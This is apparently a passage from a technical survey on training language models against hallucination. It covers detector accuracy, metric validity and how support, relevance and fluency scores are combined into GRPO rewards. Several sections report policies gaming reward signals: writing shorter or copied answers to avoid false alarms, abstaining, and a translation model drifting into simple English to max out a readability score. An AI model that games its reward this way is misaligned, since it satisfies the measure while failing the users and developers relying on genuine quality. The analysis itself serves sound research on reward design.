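The same pattern appears when a detector only has to decide whether a response contains any hallucination. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, built a reward model called HA-GRM from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained it with GRPO on the summaries and answers in RAGTruth. HA-GRM gives a verdict on the whole response and lists the unsupported spans. Its own training reward is

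- 0 if the output has the wrong format
- 1 if the format is right but the verdict is wrong
- 1 + span-F1 if both are right

On the restaurant description, answering "no hallucination" would earn 1, the overlong span 1.62 and the exact span 2. The table shows results on the RAGTruth test set, in percent. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination according to the human labels, and recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags.

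| Detector | Questions: precision | Questions: recall | Questions: F1 | All tasks: precision | All tasks: recall | All tasks: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-GRM (4B) | 70.75 | 65.00 | 67.75 | 85.88 | 71.58 | 78.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.81 | 88.12 | 51.93 | 60.50 | 89.82 | 72.30 |
| GPT-4o | 32.48 | 86.39 | 47.21 | 55.67 | 92.95 | 69.64 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36.65 | 87.50 | 51.66 | 54.83 | 91.21 | 68.49 |
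| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.83 | 96.86 | 42.02 | 44.97 | 98.71 | 61.79 |

HA-GRM has the highest overall F1, but it improves only modestly on Qwen3-4B, the model it was trained from, which scored 74.58. On descriptions from structured data, which Yu and colleagues left out of the training set, HA-GRM did slightly worse than Qwen3-4B (83.94 against 85.41). It also misses more than a quarter of the hallucinated responses. The bias that Su and colleagues describe may contribute slightly to these misses, since adding the span term to training on the verdict alone raised precision by about 3 points and lowered recall by about 1. All the general models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

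HA-GRM needs no search, but it needs human-marked spans, which are expensive to collect, and it must generate text for every output it scores. A probe takes much less compute to run because it reads activations that a model has already produced.

### What false alarms would teach a policy

About 68% of the answers that GPT-4o flagged on the question-answering part of RAGTruth were faithful. If these flags are used in a reward, each false alarm penalizes the policy for a faithful answer.

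HARPO's hallucination reward shows how such penalties add up. A response earns 1 if HA-GRM flags nothing, and otherwise loses the share of its text that is flagged, so a response with a tenth of its text flagged gets −0.1. Suppose that a response has n sentences of equal length, all faithful, and that the detector wrongly flags each one with probability q, independently of the others. The response comes through clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and on average a share q of its text is flagged, so

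expected reward = (1 − q)ⁿ − q

| False alarms per sentence | 1 sentence | 5 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Every response in the table is entirely faithful, yet the longer ones get lower rewards, and the gap widens quickly as false alarms become more common. The policy would therefore learn to write shorter responses. Real false alarms are not independent, which probably makes the problem worse. If the detector tends to flag paraphrases and inferences, the policy can avoid false alarms by copying sentences from the source. If the detector flags nearly everything, most outputs in a group get similar low rewards, and the policy has little to learn from.

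Responses get somewhat shorter even with a fairly precise detector. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HA-GRM's hallucination reward alone, its responses quickly became shorter and more cautious. False alarms make the policy overly cautious, whereas missed hallucinations earn the full reward and so let it keep making things up. A developer who picks a detector by F1 treats the two errors as roughly interchangeable despite their opposite effects.

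### Scoring relevance

In an early experiment, the Meta team asked its model who Leon Wildes is. The model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer's precision and detail level were both high, and a relevance score is meant to catch answers like this.

The simplest option is again a rating from a judge, with the same risk that the ratings bunch together.

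Comparing the policy's answer with another answer gives the judge a reference point. In the Meta team's reward, the judge is Llama-3.1-8B, the model from which training started. It writes its own answer to the question, compares that with the policy's answer and picks the better one. The policy gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The judge writes and compares in response to a single prompt, so the team didn't need to run another copy of the model to supply reference answers. Developers can also see directly from the score whether training is making the model less helpful.

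The score is coarse, however. When all four outputs in a group win, it adds the same amount to each and so has no effect. This will happen more often as the policy improves. The verdict also covers general quality, so an answer might win because it is better organized, without being more relevant.

HA-GRM similarly compares an answer with a reference answer, scoring helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity and completeness together. On a test set of answer pairs, it matched human preferences 59.91% of the time, up from 57.22% before training, so the score is still noisy. Learning this second task only slightly weakened its hallucination detection, with F1 on RAGTruth falling from 78.41 to 78.08.

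The third option, which SAFE uses, is to judge relevance claim by claim. After extracting the claims and rewriting vague references, SAFE uses a language model to judge whether each claim is relevant enough to check, and drops those that aren't. Wei and colleagues justified this step with the example of an answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower that includes the claim that the Nile is in Egypt.

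Song and colleagues left this filter out of VeriScore, partly because they had never seen a model behave like that in their experiments. When they ran SAFE on five texts, the filter removed 11% of 211 claims, or about 23, and 58% of those were relevant. One of the relevant claims was the construction date of Castello Maniace in Sicily, from an answer to a request for examples of beautiful castles. The other 42% were tautologies or weren't claims at all, so a better extraction step would have excluded them. The filter is also slow and costly, because it needs another model call for every claim.

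Five texts are a small sample, and Song and colleagues were comparing SAFE with their own method. Still, their argument is reasonable for a benchmark, where the models being tested have not been rewarded for padding their answers with irrelevant facts. Training on the score does reward padding, as the answer about Leon Wildes shows, and the Meta team had to add a relevance score when it turned VeriScore into a reward.

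SAFE's filter would only partly have solved the team's problem. Suppose the answer contains one claim about Wildes and 20 about immigration law, all true. Without the filter, precision is 21/21 and the detail level is 21. With it, precision is 1/1 and the detail level is 1. Precision is perfect either way, so the filter affects the reward only if the reward also increases with detail. To lower precision, the evaluator would have to keep the irrelevant claims in the total without counting them as successes, which gives 1/21. The filter's mistakes would then do more harm, because each relevant claim it rejected would count as an error.

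### Scoring fluency

A fluency score catches broken grammar, stray symbols, sentences that stop halfway, and phrases that repeat without end. A judge can score this, but it takes less compute to average the log-probability that an ordinary language model assigns to each token, since garbled text is full of improbable tokens. Repetition needs a separate test, because a phrase becomes easier to predict each time it recurs. One test that needs no model is to count the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. In "the hospital is the hospital is the hospital is", only 3 of the 7 sequences are distinct, while in normal prose of that length nearly all of them would be.

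Scoring fluency makes sense in LLM-CAS because its controller adds noise to a model's neurons or switches them off, which can easily damage the text. Ordinary training carries less risk, because current models almost always write fluently and the KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from that starting point. The fluency score has no effect when all the outputs in a group are equally fluent, so it matters only when an output breaks down. If fluency is scored from 0 to 1 and given a weight of 0.2, an output that turns into a loop and scores 0.2 gets 0.14 less reward than outputs that score 0.9.

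Small score differences between fluent outputs can harm training because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can amplify noise in the judge's scores. A pass mark for fluency would avoid this.

Scoring fluency separately comes from summarization research and dates from a time when programs often produced clumsy or broken sentences. Researchers commonly had people rate summaries for consistency with the source, relevance, coherence and fluency. Relevance meant that the summary had picked out the important content, coherence meant that the sentences fitted together, and fluency meant the quality of individual sentences. LLM-CAS doesn't score coherence separately, so a list of true, well-formed but disconnected sentences could get full marks for fluency. A judge that compares whole answers is more likely to detect this problem.

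## Testing whether a hallucination score measures hallucination

A valid hallucination score rises when an output contains more hallucination, and not for other reasons. Researchers test validity by checking whether the score agrees with careful human labels and with other scores meant to measure the same thing. They also check whether the agreement holds when the dataset, subject or model changes. This last check matters a good deal for a training reward, because training changes the model that writes the text.

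### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose people label 1,000 answers and find 100 hallucinated ones. Detector A flags nothing. Detector B flags 170 answers, 80 of them rightly.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Clean answers flagged | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

A has the higher accuracy and is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

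kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each flagged answers at random at its own overall rate. People flag 10% of the answers and B flags 17%, so chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.764, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53. For A, chance agreement is 0.90, which gives a kappa of 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

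Accuracy and kappa need yes-or-no labels, so a numerical score must first be converted using a cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that clean answers tend to get higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones.

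*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing method, SAC3, behaved like Detector A on responses from mental-health chatbots. It reached 90% accuracy without finding a single hallucination. Only 1.97% of the 4,418 responses in the paper's full dataset are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged nothing there would be 98% accurate.

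### Metrics that disagree with people and with each other

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. They compared six types of metric, from simple word overlap to a language-model judge, on four datasets of dialogue and question answering. For two of the datasets, they generated new answers with 37 models from five families, using five decoding methods (rules for choosing each next token). For the other two, Begin and HaluEval, they used existing responses with hallucination labels, so they could measure how well each metric agreed with the labels.

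The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over the hallucinated and clean classes and weighted by class size. Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue. UniEval is a suite of trained evaluators, and the table uses the one for factual consistency. K-BertScore measures similarity in meaning to the source text, and Q² generates questions from the output and checks the answers against the source. The ensemble combines all five. The last column gives the F1 score for flagging every response.

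| Dataset | Judge | Critic | UniEval | K-BertScore | Q² | Ensemble | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
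| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Random labels would score between 0.50 and 0.56. Q² is excellent on HaluEval's questions but worse than random on two of the Begin sets. Critic does well on the kind of dialogue it was trained on but is roughly at chance on HaluEval. The judge has the best average and never scores below 0.66, although on TopicalChat it does slightly worse than flagging everything. Kulkarni and colleagues call the judge GPT-4, but it was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

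The 0.75 for UniEval on the CMU set is misleading, because UniEval flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 responses and only about 83% of them are hallucinated. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to classify everything as hallucinated, but their method probably contributed. They set the cut-off for each numerical metric where its F1 was highest on that dataset. When most responses are hallucinated, a score with little information gets its highest F1 by flagging them all. On HaluEval's questions, where half the responses are hallucinated, UniEval flagged only 619 of 10,000.

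The ensemble came a close second on average, but it flagged every response except one in both the CMU and TopicalChat sets. On HaluEval's dialogue data it scored 0.45, far below the judge, which is one of the metrics it combines. Combining a good metric with others can therefore work worse than using it alone.

Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak, and on the Begin dataset, UniEval had a moderate negative correlation with the judge. Some disagreements arose because Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which earned them low scores from K-BertScore and high scores from Critic and the judge. A policy could therefore learn to abstain if trained on the judge's score, but would learn not to if trained on K-BertScore.

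HaluEval's hallucinations are also unusual because its creators prompted ChatGPT to write them. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned the same type of detector on different datasets. It reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but 66% to 69% on two datasets of errors that models had made without being asked to. Q²'s 0.87 on HaluEval's questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would do on the errors a policy makes during training.

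### When the answer key measures length

Many studies of hallucination detectors label answers automatically instead of using human labels. They usually use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L F1 is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives two examples of how this goes wrong.

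The rule can mark a correct answer as a hallucination. Suppose a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813". One of the answer's 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15. The rule can also pass a wrong answer. If a model is asked how many episodes a television season had and replies "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes", half the words match and F1 is 0.5.

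To compare ROUGE with a judge (GPT-4o-mini again, this time with the reference answer in its prompt), three people labelled 200 answers that the model Mistral-7B had given to questions from Google searches. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.799. The published precision, recall and agreement figures correspond to these counts:

| | Judge | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 67 of 70 | 67 of 70 |
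| Correct answers flagged | 24 of 130 | 100 of 130 |
| Precision | 73.6% | 40.1% |
| Kappa with people | 0.723 | 0.142 |

The two methods find equally many hallucinations, but ROUGE raises four times as many false alarms.

These figures don't give the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose pairs on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted. Some pairs must have been agreements, though. The judge was right on 173 of the 200 pairs and ROUGE on 97, so both were right on at least 70, which leaves at most 130 conflicts. Conflicts are still overrepresented, and so are correct answers. People accepted 65% of the sample, whereas the judge accepted between 36% and 39% of all Mistral's answers to these questions, depending on the prompt.

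Suppose the judge is right on 80% of conflicts and 95% of other answers. Its accuracy is then 87.5% if half the sample are conflicts and 90% if a third are. Correcting for the share of conflicts could instead lower the accuracy estimate if the judge and ROUGE tend to pass the same wrong answers. The sample is good evidence only about which method to believe when they conflict.

The researchers then evaluated published detectors against two sets of correctness labels, one from ROUGE and one from the judge. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's words are under its own predictions. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Eigenscore and eRank measure how spread out the model's internal activity is. The table gives AUROC on the same search questions, for prompts without examples.

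| Detector | Mistral: ROUGE key | Mistral: judge key | Llama: ROUGE key | Llama: judge key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

*The Illusion of Progress* reports the fall for perplexity on Mistral's answers as 45.9%, dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. Answer length, in the last row of the table, explains much of the change. With ROUGE as the key, counting words beats every published detector for both models, because long answers overlap less with short references. Eigenscore's correlation with length was above 0.8. Semantic entropy's AUROC falls least when the judge replaces ROUGE as the key, and on a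 set of trivia questions it even rises for Llama's answers.

A developer who picked eRank for its 0.925 would be training the policy largely to write shorter answers. Before any hallucination score goes into a reward, it should therefore predict human labels better than answer length does.

### Scores that detect some other fault

A score can also respond to a real fault other than hallucination. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested this for geometric detectors, which compute a statistic from the model's internal activity. The detectors hidden score and matrix entropy measure how spread out the token representations are. Attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

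They built answers from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", so they could change one property at a time. They made an answer false by changing the number, irrelevant by changing the question, and incoherent by repeating it with different numbers. They then recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activity as it processed each question and answer. The AUROC figures below are for arithmetic, history and counting questions combined, using the most severe version of each fault.

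| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Irrelevant | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

These figures overstate the detectors' performance, since each comes from whichever layer of the model gave the best result. Even so, the detectors barely detect false answers and are very good at detecting irrelevant ones. A composite reward that used one of them for hallucination alongside a separate relevance score would count relevance twice and truth hardly at all. An AUROC of 0.03 means that the hidden score ranks a string of contradictory answers as less hallucinated than a correct answer 97% of the time, so training on it would reward the contradictions.

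Part of the weakness comes from pooling the subjects. On arithmetic alone, the hidden score separates false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but its typical value differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with copies whose number was up to 5 higher or lower. This raised the hidden score's pooled AUROC to 0.96, even for the mildest errors. The method needs plausible alternatives to each answer, which are much harder to produce for a paragraph than for a number.

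GRPO makes a similar correction automatically, because it compares outputs for the same prompt, so differences between subjects cancel. A pooled AUROC can therefore understate how useful a score would be in training, or overstate it if the score only separates hard prompts from easy ones. The AUROC among outputs for the same prompt is more relevant.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that every hallucination detection method they analyzed performed close to chance on data unlike its training data.

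### Opposite results in two areas of medicine

GPT-4o-mini was the best evaluator on average in Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison and agreed well with people in *The Illusion of Progress*, but it missed most hallucinations by mental-health chatbots. Hussain and colleagues had it rate the severity of hallucination in each response from 1 to 10. They used the lowest cut-off they tried, because it gave the best F1, and the judge found only 9.3% of the hallucinations. On a second, public dataset it found 1.6%, and its accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 75.6% for flagging nothing. Stronger models didn't solve the problem. On the first dataset, GPT-5 found 15.4% of the hallucinations and OpenAI's o3 found 7.6%. On RAGTruth, by contrast, general models mostly erred by flagging too much.

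Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ClinHallu*, report nearly the opposite for models that answer questions about medical images. Their benchmark splits each answer into three stages: what the model sees in the image, what medical knowledge it recalls and how it reasons from the two. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, labels each stage as hallucinated or not. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of the benchmark. The judge agreed with them on 89.7% to 91.7% of the stage labels, with kappas of 0.785 to 0.831. The evaluators agreed with each other only slightly more often, on 91.0% to 93.2%.

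The gap between the two studies is real, although it could be exaggerated because one reports missed hallucinations and the other overall agreement. A kappa near 0.8 with 90% agreement implies chance agreement of about 50%, so roughly half the labels must have been "hallucinated". Even if every disagreement was a missed hallucination, the ClinHallu judge missed no more than about a quarter of the hallucinations.

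The most likely explanation is that the ClinHallu judge can compare each answer with a reference account of what the image shows, the relevant knowledge and the reasoning. In the mental-health study, the judge was given only the user's message and the chatbot's response. GPT-4o-mini did well in the two earlier studies, where it was given a source text or a list of correct answers. However, neither medical study tested this explanation by adding or removing the reference.

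Having a reference also narrows the ClinHallu judge's task. Another Qwen model wrote the references, and an automatic check kept those that had the right format and supported the correct answer. A reference that misdescribes an image could still pass this check, and the judge would then mark an accurate description as a hallucination.

Human annotators also disagree with one another. In the mental-health study, a label required agreement from three people from different groups, and a senior expert settled disputes. Individual annotators matched the final labels with an average F1 of 0.536, even after the researchers had dropped annotators who scored below 0.2. Licensed mental-health providers scored 0.426 and members of the public 0.667. If trained people disagree this much about what counts as a hallucination, some of the judge's misses may come from an unclear definition.

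Asking a language model a narrower question helped somewhat. Its rating of whether the names in a response seemed invented predicted the labels with an F1 of 0.581, compared with 0.484 for its overall hallucination rating.

### Checking a score before training on it

These results suggest a way to test a score before using it as a reward. The policy itself should generate the test outputs, because hallucinations written deliberately for a test are too easy to detect. The prompts should resemble those used in training, and each should have several outputs so that the developer can check how the score ranks them. At least two people should label each output without seeing its score. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is low, the developer should refine the definition of a hallucination before working on the evaluator.

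Hallucinations may be rare. At the 2% rate of the mental-health dataset, a random sample of 400 responses would contain about eight. The developer can look for more among responses that are likely to contain errors. Chen and colleagues at Amazon, for instance, kept questions on which a large model's answer hardly overlapped with the reference, and 35% of their final dataset is hallucinated. The evaluator being tested shouldn't select the responses, because the people labelling them would then never see the hallucinations it misses.

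A balanced test set can measure how often the evaluator accepts hallucinated outputs and how often it rejects clean ones, but it overstates precision when hallucinations are rarer in use. The best-known result in the mental-health study, a classifier with 77% precision and 67% recall, is consistent with a test set in which about half the responses are hallucinated. If only 2% were hallucinated and both error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 6%.

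If the true error rate is 10%, an estimate from 100 labelled outputs has a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, and an estimate from 200 has a margin of about 4. Because one of the two error rates is measured on hallucinated outputs and the other on clean ones, a reasonable minimum is 200 of each.

The two rates also show what the reward will do as training proceeds. Suppose an evaluator accepts 30% of hallucinated outputs and rejects 10% of clean ones, and training cuts hallucination from 20% of outputs to 5%. For every 1,000 outputs:

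| Hallucinated outputs | Accepted | Hallucinated among accepted | Rejected | Clean among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 780 | 60 (8%) | 220 | 80 (36%) |
| 50 | 870 | 15 (2%) | 130 | 95 (73%) |

At the start, most rejected outputs do contain hallucinations. By the end, nearly three in four rejected outputs are clean, although the evaluator hasn't changed. From then on, training mostly teaches the policy to avoid whatever causes the false alarms.

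The acceptance rate in this example rises by 9 points while the true share of clean outputs rises by 15. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from medical testing:

true rate = (accepted rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of clean outputs that the evaluator accepts (0.9), and q₀ is the share of hallucinated outputs that it rejects (0.7). The second row gives (0.87 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.95, which is the correct value. The correction fixes the reported average but does not make the reward on any single output more accurate.

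The correction can also require hundreds of labels. In an example with these same error rates, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled items for a 95% interval narrower than 10 points. However, the accepted rate in that example is 30%, which corrects to a true rate of zero, so the interval can't extend downward. For the first row of the table, their variance formula gives about 560 labels if people label equal numbers of clean and hallucinated outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot of 10 of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

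The correction works when the share of clean outputs changes, provided that q₀ and q₁ stay the same, but training may well change them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one model's error rates for another without justification, and a trained policy is in effect a different model from the one that produced the first labelled outputs. Better outputs may also be harder to tell apart. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), cites evidence that older word-overlap metrics could identify poor systems but struggled to separate medium from good ones. Developers therefore need to label outputs from later checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) and measure both error rates again.

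## Combining the scores into one reward

GRPO uses one reward per output, so a designer with separate scores for hallucination, relevance and fluency must choose a rule for combining them. The rule determines which faults an output can offset with high scores on the other measures. A score that barely varies between outputs has little effect on training, whatever its weight.

### Sums, products and gates

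Let S be a support score (high when the output contains little hallucination), R relevance and F fluency, each from 0 to 1. Three rules are common:

weighted sum = w_s × S + w_r × R + w_f × F

weighted geometric mean = S^w_s × R^w_r × F^w_f

gated reward = S + (R + F) / 2 if S is at least t, otherwise S

The weights add up to 1, and t is a threshold. The plain product multiplies the three scores without weights and ranks outputs in the same order as a geometric mean with equal weights.

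Suppose the policy writes three revisions of a draft. One is a good correction, one is an evasive answer with no false claims but almost no relevant content, and one is a fluent, relevant answer that still contains an error. The table gives each revision's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets, calculated as if these three were the whole group. The gate's threshold is 0.8.

| Rule | Good correction (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | Evasive answer (1.0, 0.1, 1.0) | Answer with an error (0.5, 1.0, 1.0) |
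|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.90 (+1.07) | 0.70 (−1.34) | 0.83 (+0.27) |
| Sum, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.90 (+1.14) | 0.82 (+0.16) | 0.70 (−1.30) |
| Product | 0.73 (+1.10) | 0.10 (−1.32) | 0.50 (+0.22) |
| Geometric mean, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.90 (+1.41) | 0.63 (−0.82) | 0.66 (−0.58) |
| Gate on support | 1.80 (+0.92) | 1.55 (+0.47) | 0.50 (−1.39) |

Every rule ranks the good correction first. Equal weights and the product rank the evasive answer last, while the heavier weight on support and the gate rank it above the answer with the error. In a weighted sum, the two bad answers swap places once the weight on support passes about 0.47, if the other two weights stay equal. Which bad answer is worse depends on the application. Under GRPO, second place matters even when the good correction ranks first, because training makes any output that scores above the group's mean more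 likely. Equal weights therefore reinforce the error slightly, and the gate reinforces the evasion. Only the weighted geometric mean makes both bad answers less likely here, and a different group could change that.

A weighted sum trades one score for another at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.6 for support and 0.2 for relevance, a gain of 0.1 in support offsets a loss of 0.3 in relevance, however irrelevant the answer already is. Most published rewards are still sums, with weights set by hand. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives three factual scores weights that add up to 1, then adds a tenth of a general quality score and separate terms for length and format. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds relevance, verifiability and faithfulness without weights, but treats correct format as a hard constraint. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded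 Dialogue* (2026) gives fluency a weight of 1 and hallucination a weight of −10, but the hallucination penalty covers only citations whose number matches none of the supplied passages, which is a small part of what hallucination usually means.

When scores are multiplied, the effect of raising one depends on the others. Raising support by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward of a fully relevant and fluent answer, but only 0.01 if relevance is 0.1 instead. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) multiplies a faithfulness score by answer correctness so that a faithful but wrong answer earns almost nothing. With a sum, the policy could raise faithfulness at the expense of correctness.

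Multiplying the scores can stall training. If every output in a group scores zero for relevance, every product is zero, and GRPO can't use differences in how well the outputs are supported. Multiplication also requires non-negative scores. HARPO's hallucination reward is negative when the detector flags anything, so multiplying it by a writing score would give flagged outputs a lower reward for better writing.

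Multiplying scores together also can't fix a badly chosen score. Cherif proposes HalluScore, a metric for evaluation rather than training. It is a weighted geometric mean of one minus the factual error rate (weight 0.4), coherence (0.3) and one minus the fabrication rate (0.3), and a low value for any of the three is meant to pull the total down. HalluScore's correlation with automated measures of quality was 0.103, so it accounted for about 1% of their variance. Its coherence score is the average similarity between an answer's sentences, which an answer could maximize by repeating one sentence.

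A gate makes one requirement come first, but the reward jumps at the threshold. With the gate in the table, a fully relevant and fluent answer gets 0.79 if its support is 0.79 and 1.81 if its support is 0.81. A small error by the evaluator can therefore cut an output's reward by more than half. *LazyMem* (2026), a system that selects what an AI agent should remember, softens the jump by rating faithfulness 0, 1 or 2. Only a rating of 0 fails the gate. Above that, the reward adds faithfulness and usefulness, so partly faithful content still gets some reward.

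### Transforming the scores before adding them

A sum can behave like a product if the designer transforms the scores first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, worked this out for reward models trained on human comparisons, the usual source of rewards at the time. Such a model gives an output a score r with no natural zero, and only differences between scores have a meaning. If r_ref is the score of a reference output, the probability that people prefer the new output to the reference is σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of this probability as the reward:

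reward = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂_ref)

Adding the logarithms of the two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If judgments of the two properties are independent for a given output, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good in both respects.

In their example, one response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both, so a plain sum ranks them equally. After the transformation, the probabilities multiply to 0.81 and 0.45, and training with a KL penalty of standard strength favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. The transformation also limits the gain from slightly improving a very good output. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01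 times as likely under the transformed one.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums, and counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. A larger reward model that was not used in training scored the responses. The transformed sum did better at every distance from the starting model, and its two scores were more often balanced. The gap was widest far from the starting model, where the plain sum led to reward hacking.

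If the reference is too weak, nearly every output passes and the reward flattens out too early, while if it is too strong, the transformation has almost no effect. Taking the logarithm of a judge's ratings turns a rating of zero into minus infinity, so the scale needs a floor above zero.

### Why a weight is not an influence

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a score affects the update only through its differences between outputs, and its average size is a poor measure of its influence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduced FactGRPO, and the relevance term contributed 0.03 to a mean reward near 0.3. A term that added 0.03 to every output's reward would have the same average but no effect on the update.

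When the scores are uncorrelated, a score's pull is its weight times its standard deviation within the group. Suppose that support has a weight of 0.6 and fluency 0.2, but support varies by 0.02 between outputs and fluency by 0.2:

support: 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012

fluency: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.040

Fluency pulls more than three times as hard, despite having a third of the weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express this as a correlation. For two weighted scores with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ between them, the correlation between the first score and the advantage is

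(σ₁ + ρσ₂) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. With ρ at zero, the example gives 0.29 for support and 0.96 for fluency. If ρ is below −0.3, the figure for support becomes negative. The outputs that GRPO reinforces would then tend to be the less well supported ones, although support has the largest weight. Something similar could happen with a score for detail, since answers that make more claims often contain more errors. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the division rescales all the scores by the same factor.

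Ichihara and colleagues show the effect in translation. They trained small models on the sum of two scores, one for accuracy (BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference) and one for readability. In translation from English to Japanese, the readability score varied more than the accuracy score throughout training. GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy for all three models. Llama-3.2-3B eventually stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability.

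### Equal totals

Adding the scores also loses information about how each one contributed to the reward. For image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) state formally in *BalCapRL* that if the scores are added before GRPO normalizes them, an output's advantage depends only on its total, given the other outputs in the group. With equal weights, (0.9, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.9, 0.7) therefore get the same advantage, although the second answer contains much more hallucination. A designer who chooses equal weights is treating those two answers as equally good, perhaps without meaning to, so this is not exactly a flaw in GRPO.

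Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, ran into a case where equal totals are clearly a problem. Their method, FSPO, trains a model that reasons before it answers. A checker, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia and gives it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The reward is

reward = answer score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + average sentence score

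A wrong answer in which every sentence is supported earns 0 + 1 = 1, the same reward as a right answer in which every sentence is neutral (1 + 0 = 1).

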